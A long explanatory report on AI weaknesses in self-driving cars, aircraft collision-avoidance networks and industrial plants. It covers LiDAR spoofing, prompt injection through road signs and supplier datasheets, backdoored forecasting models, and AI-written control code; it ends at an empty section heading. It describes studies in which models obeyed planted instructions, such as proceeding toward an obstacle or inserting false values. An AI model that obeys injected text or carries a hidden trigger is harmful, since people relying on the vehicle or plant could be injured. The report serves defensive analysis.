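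Two of the programs had a rule that compared the network's planned path with the next point on the satellite-navigation route. If the path pointed too far away from that point, the program steered towards the route instead. When the researchers switched this rule off, one car left its lane, but the other still followed the road, probably because of the controller that turned its planned path into steering commands. In at least 30% of places in the simulated town, the rule alone made steering attacks on one program impossible. But the rule depends on satellite navigation, which attackers can spoof.

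Tracking objects from frame to frame also makes a car harder to fool. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that hid objects from a network more than 70% of the time could have no effect on a complete driving system. Detecting an object in three frames out of ten may be enough for the car to brake.

Other systems have less protection. The same paper cites an attack in which patterns on the road surface made an automatic lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted. *Beyond Crash* (2026) tested a driving model on a physical platform by showing it patterns on a phone screen. One pattern turned the steering an average of 20.5 degrees to the left, and another turned it 13.1 degrees to the right. Testing the network alone therefore can't establish whether a wrong prediction will become a wrong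 manoeuvre, because that depends on the whole system.

### Lasers, mirrors and stripes

Many self-driving cars also measure distance with LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance is:

distance = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo returns, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object is 30 metres away. An attacker with another laser can add false echoes that may look like an obstacle, or drown out the real ones so that the sensor misses an obstacle.

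Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested LiDAR spoofing on moving vehicles. Their equipment found and followed a car's LiDAR from 110 metres away. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, the attack removed objects from its view at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which may be too close to stop in time at that speed.

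Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, a widely used self-driving program, and it crashed into a mock car. This is stronger evidence than a wrong symbol, but the crash happened in a separate removal test under much easier conditions, at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. The crash shows that the attack can get through a complete driving system, and the faster test shows that it can affect the sensor at normal road speeds, but neither test shows both.

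Some newer LiDARs have a defence called pulse fingerprinting. The sensor varies the gap between its pulses and accepts only echoes with the same gap. This stopped earlier attacks, but Sato and colleagues got past it by using partial knowledge of how the sensor scans. A more complicated fingerprint would either need more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes, or leave less power for measuring distant objects.

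Fingerprinting also can't detect a mirror, because a mirror reflects the sensor's own pulses. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) found that ordinary flat mirrors could add objects to a LiDAR's view or remove them, and that this could trigger dangerous driving in a simulator.

A car's vision system can misjudge distance too. With two cameras side by side, a program can find the same point in both images and calculate its distance from how far the point shifts between them. If an object has identical stripes, the program may match a stripe in one image with a neighbouring stripe in the other and get the distance wrong. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can cause this error, which might lead to a collision.

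### Does a second kind of sensor help?

Combining a camera with LiDAR, known as sensor fusion, often makes a car harder to fool, because an attack on one sensor, such as a pattern on a poster or a laser aimed at the LiDAR, need not affect the other. Some attacks still succeed. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2021 attack in which 3D-printed objects evaded all the fusion systems tested by misleading camera and LiDAR together. In 2022 another group fooled eight perception programs, some of which used both sensors, by attacking only the LiDAR. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) studies coordinated attacks on both.

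The result of an attack depends partly on which sensor the car gives more weight when its sensors disagree. According to *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), removing an object from the LiDAR's view leads to a collision only if LiDAR data dominates the sensor fusion and the attack continues until the car is close. Making the car brake whenever either sensor detects an obstacle would defeat attacks that hide an object from one sensor, but an attacker could then stop the car by making the more easily fooled sensor detect an obstacle that isn't there.

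Many self-driving cars find their position by comparing LiDAR measurements with a detailed map. In tests of three popular methods on real vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) shifted the calculated position by more than 4.2 metres, which is over a lane's width. A car with such an error could look up the wrong part of the map or miss a traffic light. Inertial sensors can help protect against this, and they are harder to attack from the roadside because they measure acceleration and rotation inside the car.

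*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger version of the attack that also works in cities and indoors, where earlier versions often failed. It also presents a defence that compares the position estimated from the LiDAR with the movement measured by the inertial sensors. If the LiDAR data show a sideways jump that the inertial sensors didn't record, the LiDAR is probably wrong. The defence detected the attack accurately and reduced the position error. Inertial sensors can't replace the LiDAR for long, because their small errors add up, and they can't detect a hidden pedestrian.

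### Text that a car may obey

Some experimental cars and robots use vision-language models, which interpret images and answer in text. These models may handle unusual situations better than older systems because they can, for example, read a handwritten sign about a flooded road. But they may also follow a sign that an attacker has put up, which is a form of prompt injection.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether signs could control DriveLM, a driving system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about the road. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, signs the researchers had optimised on other images produced their chosen command in 82% of new images. Without a sign, the model gave that command only 2% of the time.

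They also put printed signs in front of a small robot car while another robot blocked its way. The correct command was to stop. The table shows how often the model issued the command to proceed instead.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case GPT-4o recognised that the car might collide with something but still told it to proceed because of the sign. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to fool than InternVL, a smaller open model, because GPT-4o reads text better. Newer models read even better, so they might be more vulnerable unless their developers have also trained them to question what they read. GPT-4o is several generations old, and these results don't show how current models would behave.

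DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians in two examples with simple signs, but one of the signs fooled it after a redesign. The robot-car figures count the commands the model gave in response to photographs, not collisions.

Misleading text can also cause other errors. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test in which such text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a model reason for too long, a delay that can be as dangerous as a wrong answer if the car has to brake.

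A filter that removed all text from the camera's images would stop these attacks, but it would also remove the text on a road worker's stop sign. Requiring proof of who gave an instruction might work for a household robot that can recognise its owners, but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system must check whether an instruction suits the situation. For example, a part of the system that doesn't read signs could confirm that the road is clear before the car follows a sign to turn left.

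### Has such an attack caused a crash?

One argument against worrying about these attacks is that investigators have not attributed any recorded crash to one, though this is hard to confirm. Laskov (2026), in *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, points to a survey of attacks on car vision systems up to September 2026 and mentions no crash, but a short post about research wouldn't necessarily mention one.

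Even if the claim is true, it is only weak evidence that the attacks would fail. A laser leaves no mark on the road, and an attacker can take down a poster or clear a display before anyone investigates. The car's records may show only that it missed an object, which also happens without an attack. To tell the difference, investigators would need the original camera images and LiDAR measurements from the seconds before the crash.

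The lack of known cases suggests that such attacks are rare. Someone who wants to cause an accident can remove a stop sign, which also deceives human drivers and requires no knowledge of neural networks. In most cars, a driver can still override the car's response to a false sign. A driverless taxi lacks that protection, and a false stop sign or obstacle could also make it block traffic without causing a crash.

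## Can a neural network in an aircraft be proved safe?

Engineers can prove some things about small neural networks, for example that a collision-avoidance network never advises flying straight on when another aircraft approaches head-on. It is much harder to prove that an aircraft using the network is safe, because that also depends on the pilot, the sensors and how the aircraft moves. When the network reads camera images, engineers struggle even to define the inputs that a proof should cover.

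### Why tracing the code is not enough

Engineers who develop aviation software normally document what the software must do, write code that does it, and trace each line of code back to a requirement. They must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement.

Tracing software to its requirements works poorly for a neural network. An engineer can easily trace the code that runs the network, which only multiplies, adds and compares numbers. But the network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set by training, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

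Testing alone can't fill this gap. A common target for failures that could destroy an airliner is less than one in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure:

−ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

A single aircraft would have to fly for more than 340,000 years. Simulation is faster, but only covers the situations that somebody has simulated.

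### ACAS Xu, a table turned into networks

Researchers have studied this problem most closely on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its horizontal part gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven values, including the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, both aircraft's speeds and the previous advisory.

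The designers calculated in advance how good each advisory would be in each situation, and stored the scores in a table. During a flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the advisory with the best score. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a reduced version with 120 million situations and five scores for each. At four bytes per score, it was still too large for the computers in existing aircraft:

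120 million × 5 × 4 bytes = 2.4 gigabytes

Researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in about a thousandth of the storage space. The version that other researchers usually analyse has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has only about 13,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

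The compression can change the advice, because a small error in the scores may change which advisory scores best. If the table gives a left turn 10.0 and a right turn 9.9, a network that estimates 9.9 and 10.0 is nearly right about both scores but picks the wrong direction. With ordinary training, the networks matched the table's turn advisories in only 72% to 74% of cases. Julian and colleagues then increased the penalty for errors that lowered the best score or raised the others, and agreement rose to between 90% and 94%.

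An advisory that differs from the table's is not always worse. In millions of simulated encounters, the networks did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly because they smoothed out abrupt changes between neighbouring table entries. But where the two disagree, a network could still advise a turn towards the intruder in an encounter the simulations did not cover. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes compressing the table without a neural network, using a structure that reaches each answer through a series of yes-or-no decisions.

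### How a proof works

A proof starts with a property that the network should have. One of the original ACAS Xu properties requires a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone. Engineers turn this into a range for each input and a condition on the outputs, here that "clear of conflict" never has the best score. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the condition holds for every combination of inputs in those ranges, or to find a counterexample.

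The networks in ACAS Xu consist of units that add up their weighted inputs and output the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A unit is on in the first case and off in the second. A tiny network with two inputs and two such units shows how the verifier works:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose both inputs can take any value from −1 to 1, and the output y must never exceed 1.2. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

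1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2.
2. The first unit's output, h₁, therefore lies between 0 and 2.
3. The second unit subtracts 1 from the sum, which gives a value between −3 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
4. The output y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

The property is true, but the upper bound of 2 is too high to prove it. For y to reach 2, h₁ would have to be 2 while h₂ was 0. This is impossible, because any inputs that raise h₁ to 2 also raise h₂ to 1. Interval bounds are loose because they don't account for this connection.

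Better verifiers use linear bounds, which track how each unit depends on the inputs. If s is the sum of the inputs, h₁ is at most s/2 + 1, and h₂ is at least 0 and at least s − 1. Combining these bounds shows that y is at most 1.5, which is closer but still not enough.

The verifier can now split the problem into cases, according to which units are on:

| First unit | Second unit | Sum of the inputs | Output y |
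|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −2 to 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | Equal to the sum, so at most 1 |
| On | On | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Off | On | Impossible | None |

The output never exceeds 1, which proves the property. If the limit had been 0.5, the second case would have provided a counterexample, because inputs of 0.6 and 0.3 give an output of 0.9.

The verifier could also split the inputs into smaller ranges. With 400 squares, each 0.1 wide, interval bounds alone would show that y never exceeds 1.2. Splitting works well with a few inputs, but the number of pieces grows very quickly as the number of inputs increases.

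Splitting by units can also produce too many cases to check one by one. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, each either on or off, so there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In practice, many units stay on or stay off throughout the chosen input ranges, and good bounds let the verifier rule out large groups of cases at once.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first verifier of its kind designed for deep neural networks. Its developers used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

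Verifiers are now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The competition included 186 ACAS Xu cases, each testing one of the ten original properties on one network, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. Three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. A counterexample is a situation in which the network breaks the property, but it does not necessarily mean that the aircraft would collide.

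The table shows the best result on four sets of cases. One set, from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concerns networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last.

| Task | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Component life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generated camera images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
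| Photograph classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tools did very well on some large networks with only five varying inputs, and worse on smaller networks in which every pixel of a photograph could change. This comparison is rough because the photograph task excluded many easy cases.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting and solved 94% of the problems in the main part of the competition. Vibecheck came second with 92% and had no recorded wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, a tool that writes software.

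### Can the verifier be wrong?

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to provide a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool with a known bug made 955 of these errors, but the fourth-placed tool made 94 and the winner made one.

The real number may be higher. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they recognise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. They want every tool to eventually output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

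Rounding can also make a proof wrong. Verifiers often calculate as if numbers had unlimited precision, but computers round after each step, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 exactly. Subtracting first gives 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a proof about a neural network. They chose 64 images for which a verifier had proved that small changes could not alter a network's answer. They darkened each image until the proof only just held, then searched for a tiny change that contradicted it. Using five common methods of running the network, they found such a change in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and method.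 With the least precise method, they succeeded for half of the images.

Jia and Rinard deliberately looked for borderline cases, so a network would rarely make such errors in normal use. But their results show that a proof may not hold if the aircraft's computer does the calculations differently from the verifier. Proving the property for a slightly wider range of inputs doesn't guarantee safety either. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers allow for the rounding errors of the exact software in use, or that engineers restrict the network to numbers for which rounding cannot change the result.

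### Checking every entry in the table

The ten ACAS Xu properties cover only part of what the system must do. A stricter requirement is that the networks agree with the table in every situation. Ordinary networks don't meet this requirement, but engineers can find all the disagreements and store the right answers separately.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested this method at the German Aerospace Center. They used two simplified, open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. One gives horizontal advice and the other vertical advice. The method has three steps:

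1. Train the networks on every entry in the table.
2. Run the networks on every entry and store the right answer wherever they are wrong.
3. In operation, look in the small table of corrections first, and use the network only if it has no entry for the situation.

The horizontal system has 40 networks with 53,792 entries each, or about 2.2 million in total, so a computer can check every entry. The networks in the best designs were right on at least 97% of the entries. The networks and corrections together took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for the horizontal system, and more than ten times less for the vertical system.

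The combined system always agrees with the table at the points it lists, but real measurements usually fall between those points. The original ACAS Xu table deals with this by using the nearest entry. If the new system rounded its measurements in the same way, the researchers would have checked every input.

The test was also much smaller than the real problem. The horizontal system assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and the tables for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger. Even a network that matches the table perfectly is only as safe as the table. If the designers based the table on a wrong assumption about how quickly a drone can turn, the network will reproduce the mistake.

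### From a single decision to a whole flight

Most proofs about ACAS Xu concern one decision at a time. But each turn changes the situation for the next decision, and a series of reasonable decisions could still lead to a collision. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that nobody had proved that the 45 networks would always prevent a collision.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for such a proof by working backwards from a collision. They defined a collision as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. For each possible collision, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and checked whether the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were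 more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the encounter would have begun. To keep the number of positions manageable, they rounded the inputs to the networks.

If rounding the networks' inputs produced a path to a collision, the researchers used finer rounding until they found a collision that also occurred with the original networks. They found such collisions even though their assumptions favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the drone followed every advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. When they limited the drone's speed more strictly, they could prove that the version with rounded inputs was safe.

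These collisions show that proving properties of single decisions is not enough, though they involved an early prototype and don't show that later versions are unsafe. Real conditions are also harder than the assumptions, because a person needs time to check an advisory before following it. If two aircraft fly towards each other at 200 feet per second each, a five-second delay brings them 2,000 feet closer.

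Researchers now test tools for this kind of proof in a separate competition from VNN-COMP, which covers only the neural network. Sasaki (2026) describes this competition, which is for systems in which a network controls something that moves.

### Landing and taxiing by camera

Researchers are also developing networks that use a camera to find a runway, guide a landing or steer an aircraft along a taxiway. These are harder to verify than ACAS Xu because their inputs are images. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can describe every relevant intruder with a few ranges of numbers, but no formula describes every picture a camera might take of a runway in rain, in low sun or with worn markings.

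One approach is to start from a real photograph and prove that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel changes slightly. The proof covers some camera noise, but not a different view or an adversarial sticker.

Another method is to prove that the network's answer stays the same when the camera moves. In a VNN-COMP task with indoor scenes, the movements are tiny, for example a rotation of 0.00025 degrees or a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. A landing aircraft moves further than that in a millionth of a second, so an engineer would need an enormous number of such proofs to cover a whole approach.

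A third approach replaces the camera with an image generator, a second neural network that draws the view from a given position. One VNN-COMP task uses this approach for an aircraft that taxis by camera. The generator has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading angle, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and the steering network as one network and checks whether the steering command stays close to that of a simpler controller for all inputs within the given ranges.

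This reduces the problem to a few numbers, as in ACAS Xu, but the proof covers only the images the generator can draw. If the generator has never learned to draw a wet taxiway, the proof doesn't cover wet taxiways.

A similar task from road traffic shows that such checks can find errors. A generator network draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. In 2026 the two best tools proved this in eight of 21 cases, found a counterexample in 12 and could not solve one. The error in a counterexample may come from the generator, which may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance, or from the second network. An engineer would have to look at the image to tell which. A counterexample may not matter if no real camera could produce the image.

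### How far learned functions have got

Julian and colleagues mention a successful flight test on NASA's Ikhana drone in 2014, but describe it as a test of ACAS Xu and not of the version compressed into neural networks. The flight is therefore not evidence that the neural networks are ready for use.

Existing methods may be enough for less critical functions. Aviation software is assigned a level from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that some learned functions, including one that recognises runway signs, can fit the usual development process up to level C. This work shows that approval may be possible but does not itself constitute approval.

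They consider the usual methods insufficient at levels A and B, and cite a review which found that no single method is enough at every level. Formal proofs, in-flight monitoring and limits built into the design each provide only part of the evidence.

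## What new weaknesses does AI bring into a plant's control systems?

AI can make a plant less safe even if nobody attacks it. A model that predicts pump failures may become less accurate as the pumps wear, and control code written by a language model may contain mistakes that nobody notices. AI also gives attackers new targets, because they can corrupt the data a model learns from or hide instructions in a manual that an AI assistant reads. The harm depends largely on where in the plant the AI is used and who or what acts on its output.

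### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which sorts them into levels by their distance from the machinery. CISA and ASD's ACSC use the model in their joint guidance of December 2025 to show where AI may appear. The table adapts their examples to a water plant.

| Level | In a water plant | Example of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | None, but the readings train models at higher levels |
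| 1: Local controllers | PLCs | A small pre-trained model that detects anomalies |
| 2: Local supervision | Operators' screens | A model that looks for early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Historian | A model that predicts when a pump will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office computers | A language model that drafts work orders |

A mistake at level 1 can reach the machinery within a fraction of a second, before anyone has checked it, while a wrong maintenance forecast at level 3 may take weeks to cause a breakdown. AI in the office can also do physical harm, for example if an assistant drafts a work order for the wrong pump and a technician follows it.

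### The joint guidance

The nine agencies behind the guidance give plant operators four principles:

1. Understand AI and its risks, and train the staff who work with it.
2. Check whether the plant needs AI at all, since an established tool may do the job, and protect the data it uses.
3. Decide who is responsible for the AI, and test it away from the running plant first.
4. Keep people in charge of it, and be ready to bypass it if it fails.

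The guidance also lists ten risks. Only one, manipulation of the AI's data, models or software, always involves an attacker. Another, poor data, may result from an accident or from tampering. The other eight need no attacker: drift, decisions that nobody can explain, false alarms, difficulty in complying with regulations, overreliance, incompatibility with older equipment, added complexity and unreliable answers. A utility that left AI entirely to its cybersecurity team could therefore overlook most of these risks.

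### Poisoned forecasts

Grid operators forecast the next day's demand to decide which power stations to run. PJM, which supplies 65 million people in the US, has tested machine-learning models for this, trained on the past seven years of records (PJM, 2024). An attacker who could alter such records might be able to make the forecasts too low.

Suppose tomorrow's demand will peak at 10,000 megawatts (MW). The operator schedules enough power stations to meet the forecast plus a reserve of 600 MW, which would cover the loss of the largest station, at 500 MW. A poisoned model forecasts 3% too little:

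- Forecast: 10,000 × 0.97 = 9,700 MW
- Scheduled: 9,700 + 600 = 10,300 MW
- Real reserve: 10,300 − 10,000 = 300 MW

If the largest station now fails, the operator is 200 MW short and may have to cut off some customers. With an accurate forecast, the operator would have had 100 MW to spare.

A 3% error would not look suspicious on a single day, since grid operators usually aim to keep errors at or below 3% (S&P Global, 2023). But ordinary forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so an operator who tracked the errors would notice if the forecasts were always low. The operator could also buy power or bring fast-starting power stations online once demand began to exceed the forecast.

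A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally until a certain pattern, called a trigger, appears in its input. The attacker plants the backdoor by poisoning the training data. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, tested this on models that forecast solar power and other local energy sources for four simulated grids. In one task, a program used the forecasts to run each grid as cheaply as possible. The cost was on average 1.3% above the lowest possible with a clean model, and 18.5% above it with the triggered backdoor.

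Two anomaly detectors did hardly better than chance at spotting the poisoned data, and the poisoned model was almost as accurate as a clean one when the trigger was absent. In one example, the model forecast too much solar power, so the batteries held too little energy for the evening and the grid had to restrict electric car charging. Without that option, the scheduling program would have found no workable plan. However, the attacker also has to get the trigger into the model's input later, and the simulation included no operator who might have questioned the forecast.

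Backdoors can also hide faults. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) poisoned a model that looks for voltage faults on a simulated grid. Poisoning 10% of the training data was enough for a trigger to make the model classify faults as normal operation. On clean data, the poisoned models were right 84% of the time, compared with 87% for a clean model, so an ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the attack. The researchers assumed that the attacker had a lot of access and could take part in the training.

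*Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) describes attempts by teams at two US universities to subvert machine-learning models of the kind that might one day help run small nuclear reactors. Both teams succeeded, for example by making a model misclassify a sudden change in a reactor's state. They used test systems, not a working reactor.

### Drift

A model learns how a plant behaved in the past, but the plant keeps changing. *BALLAST* (2026) notes that pumps gradually lose efficiency as they wear, which maintenance staff regard as normal. In its simulations, a model of the plant needed retraining once the equipment's behaviour had drifted by more than about 15%. The paper estimates that retraining would take two to four days but does not measure this.

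*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends a separate program to handle sudden changes that cause false alarms, such as the pump's new impeller. The program recognises the change, suspends the detector and starts the retraining. This stops the false alarms but leaves the plant without that detector during retraining, and an attacker might cause a change on purpose to have it suspended.

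Retraining can also make a detector worse. Shi and colleagues updated detectors to follow recent data in 15 combinations of detector and dataset, and only four improved. On the SWaT dataset, the score of GeCo, the program that derives readable models of a process, fell by 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A plant should therefore test an updated model against the old one before switching.

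Forecasting models can be wrong when conditions are unlike their training data, as happened on working grids during a winter storm. On 23 December 2022, PJM expected a peak of about 127,000 MW, but the actual peak was about 136,000 MW according to the American Public Power Association, or 140,500 MW according to S&P Global. PJM explained that its model's training data included no such sudden drop in temperature on a holiday weekend.

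The error was at least twice the 3% in the poisoning example, and nobody had tampered with anything. Many power stations were also unavailable or failed to deliver during the storm. PJM avoided a gridwide disaster partly because its operators had scheduled more power than the forecast and the reserve rules called for.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection can reach a plant through any text that a language model reads, including suppliers' datasheets, maintenance notes and sensor logs. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested five models on six industrial tasks, such as writing a work order from sensor logs and a technician's notes. They added malicious instructions either to the document or to the end of the user's request. Overall, 65.1% of the 3,000 attempts succeeded. The rate was 57% for instructions in the document, which a supplier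 or contractor could insert most easily.

Three small open models followed the instructions in 84% to 90% of attempts, GPT-4o in 56% and a Claude Sonnet model in 11%. But even the Claude model followed 45% of the instructions to replace a true value with a false one, and GPT-4o followed all of them. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction, whereas an order to ignore all previous instructions is obviously suspicious. For maintenance work orders, false values got through in 97% of attempts across all models.

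These figures probably overstate the danger from the newest models, since four of the five models tested were old or small. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studied instructions planted in the logs that security assistants read, and reports that models of the kind used in commercial products now largely resist direct instructions. Watson and colleagues also used invented documents and didn't test whether a plant's staff would have noticed the false values. They recommend checking important values against a second source.

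Attackers can also mislead an assistant through the plant's measurements. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) used NASA's simulated engine data to test a language-model agent that decided how urgently a jet engine needed maintenance. Although the agent's prompt included a defence against injection, text planted in a manual changed its decision in 29% of attempts, and small changes to the sensor data changed it in 54%.

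The researchers then added checks that did not rely on the language model. One check relies on an engine's remaining life never rising as the engine runs, and falling by at most one flight with each flight flown. If a model predicts 40 more flights and, ten flights later, predicts 90, the second prediction is suspect. With these checks, the attacks' success rates fell to 0% for planted text and 12% for altered sensor data. The checks covered only the urgency of the work, so planted text could still change other parts of the work order, such as which part to replace.

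### AI-written control code

Language models can write programs for PLCs, but a program that runs without errors may still control the machinery wrongly. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a gripper that has to pick up an object before a lift rises. The AI-written program closes the gripper, waits for a fixed time and starts the lift. If the gripper takes slightly longer than usual, the lift rises without the object. A correct program would wait for a sensor to confirm the grip.

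Kim and colleagues tested models on 100 tasks in a simulated plant, under a total of 473 conditions. GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which several jobs shared the same equipment. The researchers also checked whether each program had the required format, inputs and outputs. In 37% of the cases where GPT-5.5's program passed this check, it still failed the task or broke a safety rule, for example by moving a machine when that was not allowed.

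Four systems that combined GPT-5.5 with automatic checking did not do consistently better. One approved a program that could never finish its task. The program would not release an object until the next machine confirmed receipt, but that machine could not receive the object until the program released it. The system had written both the program and the rules for checking it, and made the same mistake in both.

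Timing also matters when testing such code. A PLC updates its outputs in every cycle, so an output that is wrong for a single cycle may briefly start a motor. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, compared AI-written programs with correct ones after every cycle. Across eight models and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled, meaning they could run, but only 72% behaved correctly. Among 157 faulty programs examined more closely, checking every fifth cycle missed 34, and checking only the last cycle missed 98.

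Testing also improved the code. The share of correct programs rose from 75% to 83% when a system wrote several versions of each program, repaired those that did not compile and used its own tests to choose one. Both studies ran the code in software, without real machinery. Newer models will probably do better, but an engineer still needs to test the code on a simulation of the actual plant, including slow valves and stuck sensors, before loading it into a PLC.

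### Shared data and suppliers' connections

Training a model often means copying data from many parts of a plant into one place, where an attacker can steal it all at once. CISA and ASD's ACSC consider network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic especially valuable to attackers because this information stays useful for years. Such data can make an attack more effective, as it did for the AI agents in PLCBench.

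The model can also leak data. The survey *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) warns that attackers may recover confidential designs or maintenance logs by questioning a language model trained on them. The agencies recommend sending only the necessary data out of the plant's network and not giving the AI system a permanent connection back in.

Operators may also acquire AI they did not ask for. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. The agencies advise operators to have suppliers disclose such features in the contract, to ask whether the device works offline, and to insist on being able to switch the AI off. Otherwise, a new device could open a path around the plant's firewall, much like the unrecorded modems in water systems.

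Even an upgrade that the operator knows about can go wrong. On 6 December 2022, the Texas grid operator ERCOT started using an upgraded version of its main forecasting system. It counted the effect of holidays twice, so its forecasts were too low. ERCOT found the problem in the days before a winter storm, but according to one of its forecasters, its backup system was less accurate than the main one would have been. Demand on 22 December was 8% above the forecast.

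S&P Global lists the upgrade among the causes of the error. The supplier, Itron, denied that its software was at fault and said ERCOT had chosen other forecasts because it hadn't had time to test the new features thoroughly. Either way, a plant should test a supplier's changes before it depends on them and keep a backup that is good enough to use.

### What happens to the operators?

False alarms from AI can distract operators or cause unnecessary shutdowns, and their number can be hard to predict. Arunkumar and colleagues first set their engine monitor to refer 5% of normal cases to a person, but it referred 14%. After wrongly rejecting a reading, the monitor kept comparing new readings with outdated ones, so one false alarm could lead to more. When the researchers set the threshold using whole engine histories instead, the monitor referred 2.7%.

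An AI system with few false alarms may cause the opposite problem, because operators come to rely on it. Suppose a model detects 95% of faults, and an operator who checks independently detects 80%. Together they miss only 1%:

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01

If the operator starts to trust the model and detects only 20% of the faults it misses, they miss 4% together:

0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

This is still better than the operator alone, who would miss 20%. But if the model fails or an attacker switches it off, the plant depends on an operator who is out of practice.

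The agencies warn that staff may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. They cite no experiment that measured this loss, but the skills matter, since some US water utilities had to run their equipment manually for long periods after the attacks of July 2026. The agencies recommend training operators to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine.

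### What does a plant gain?

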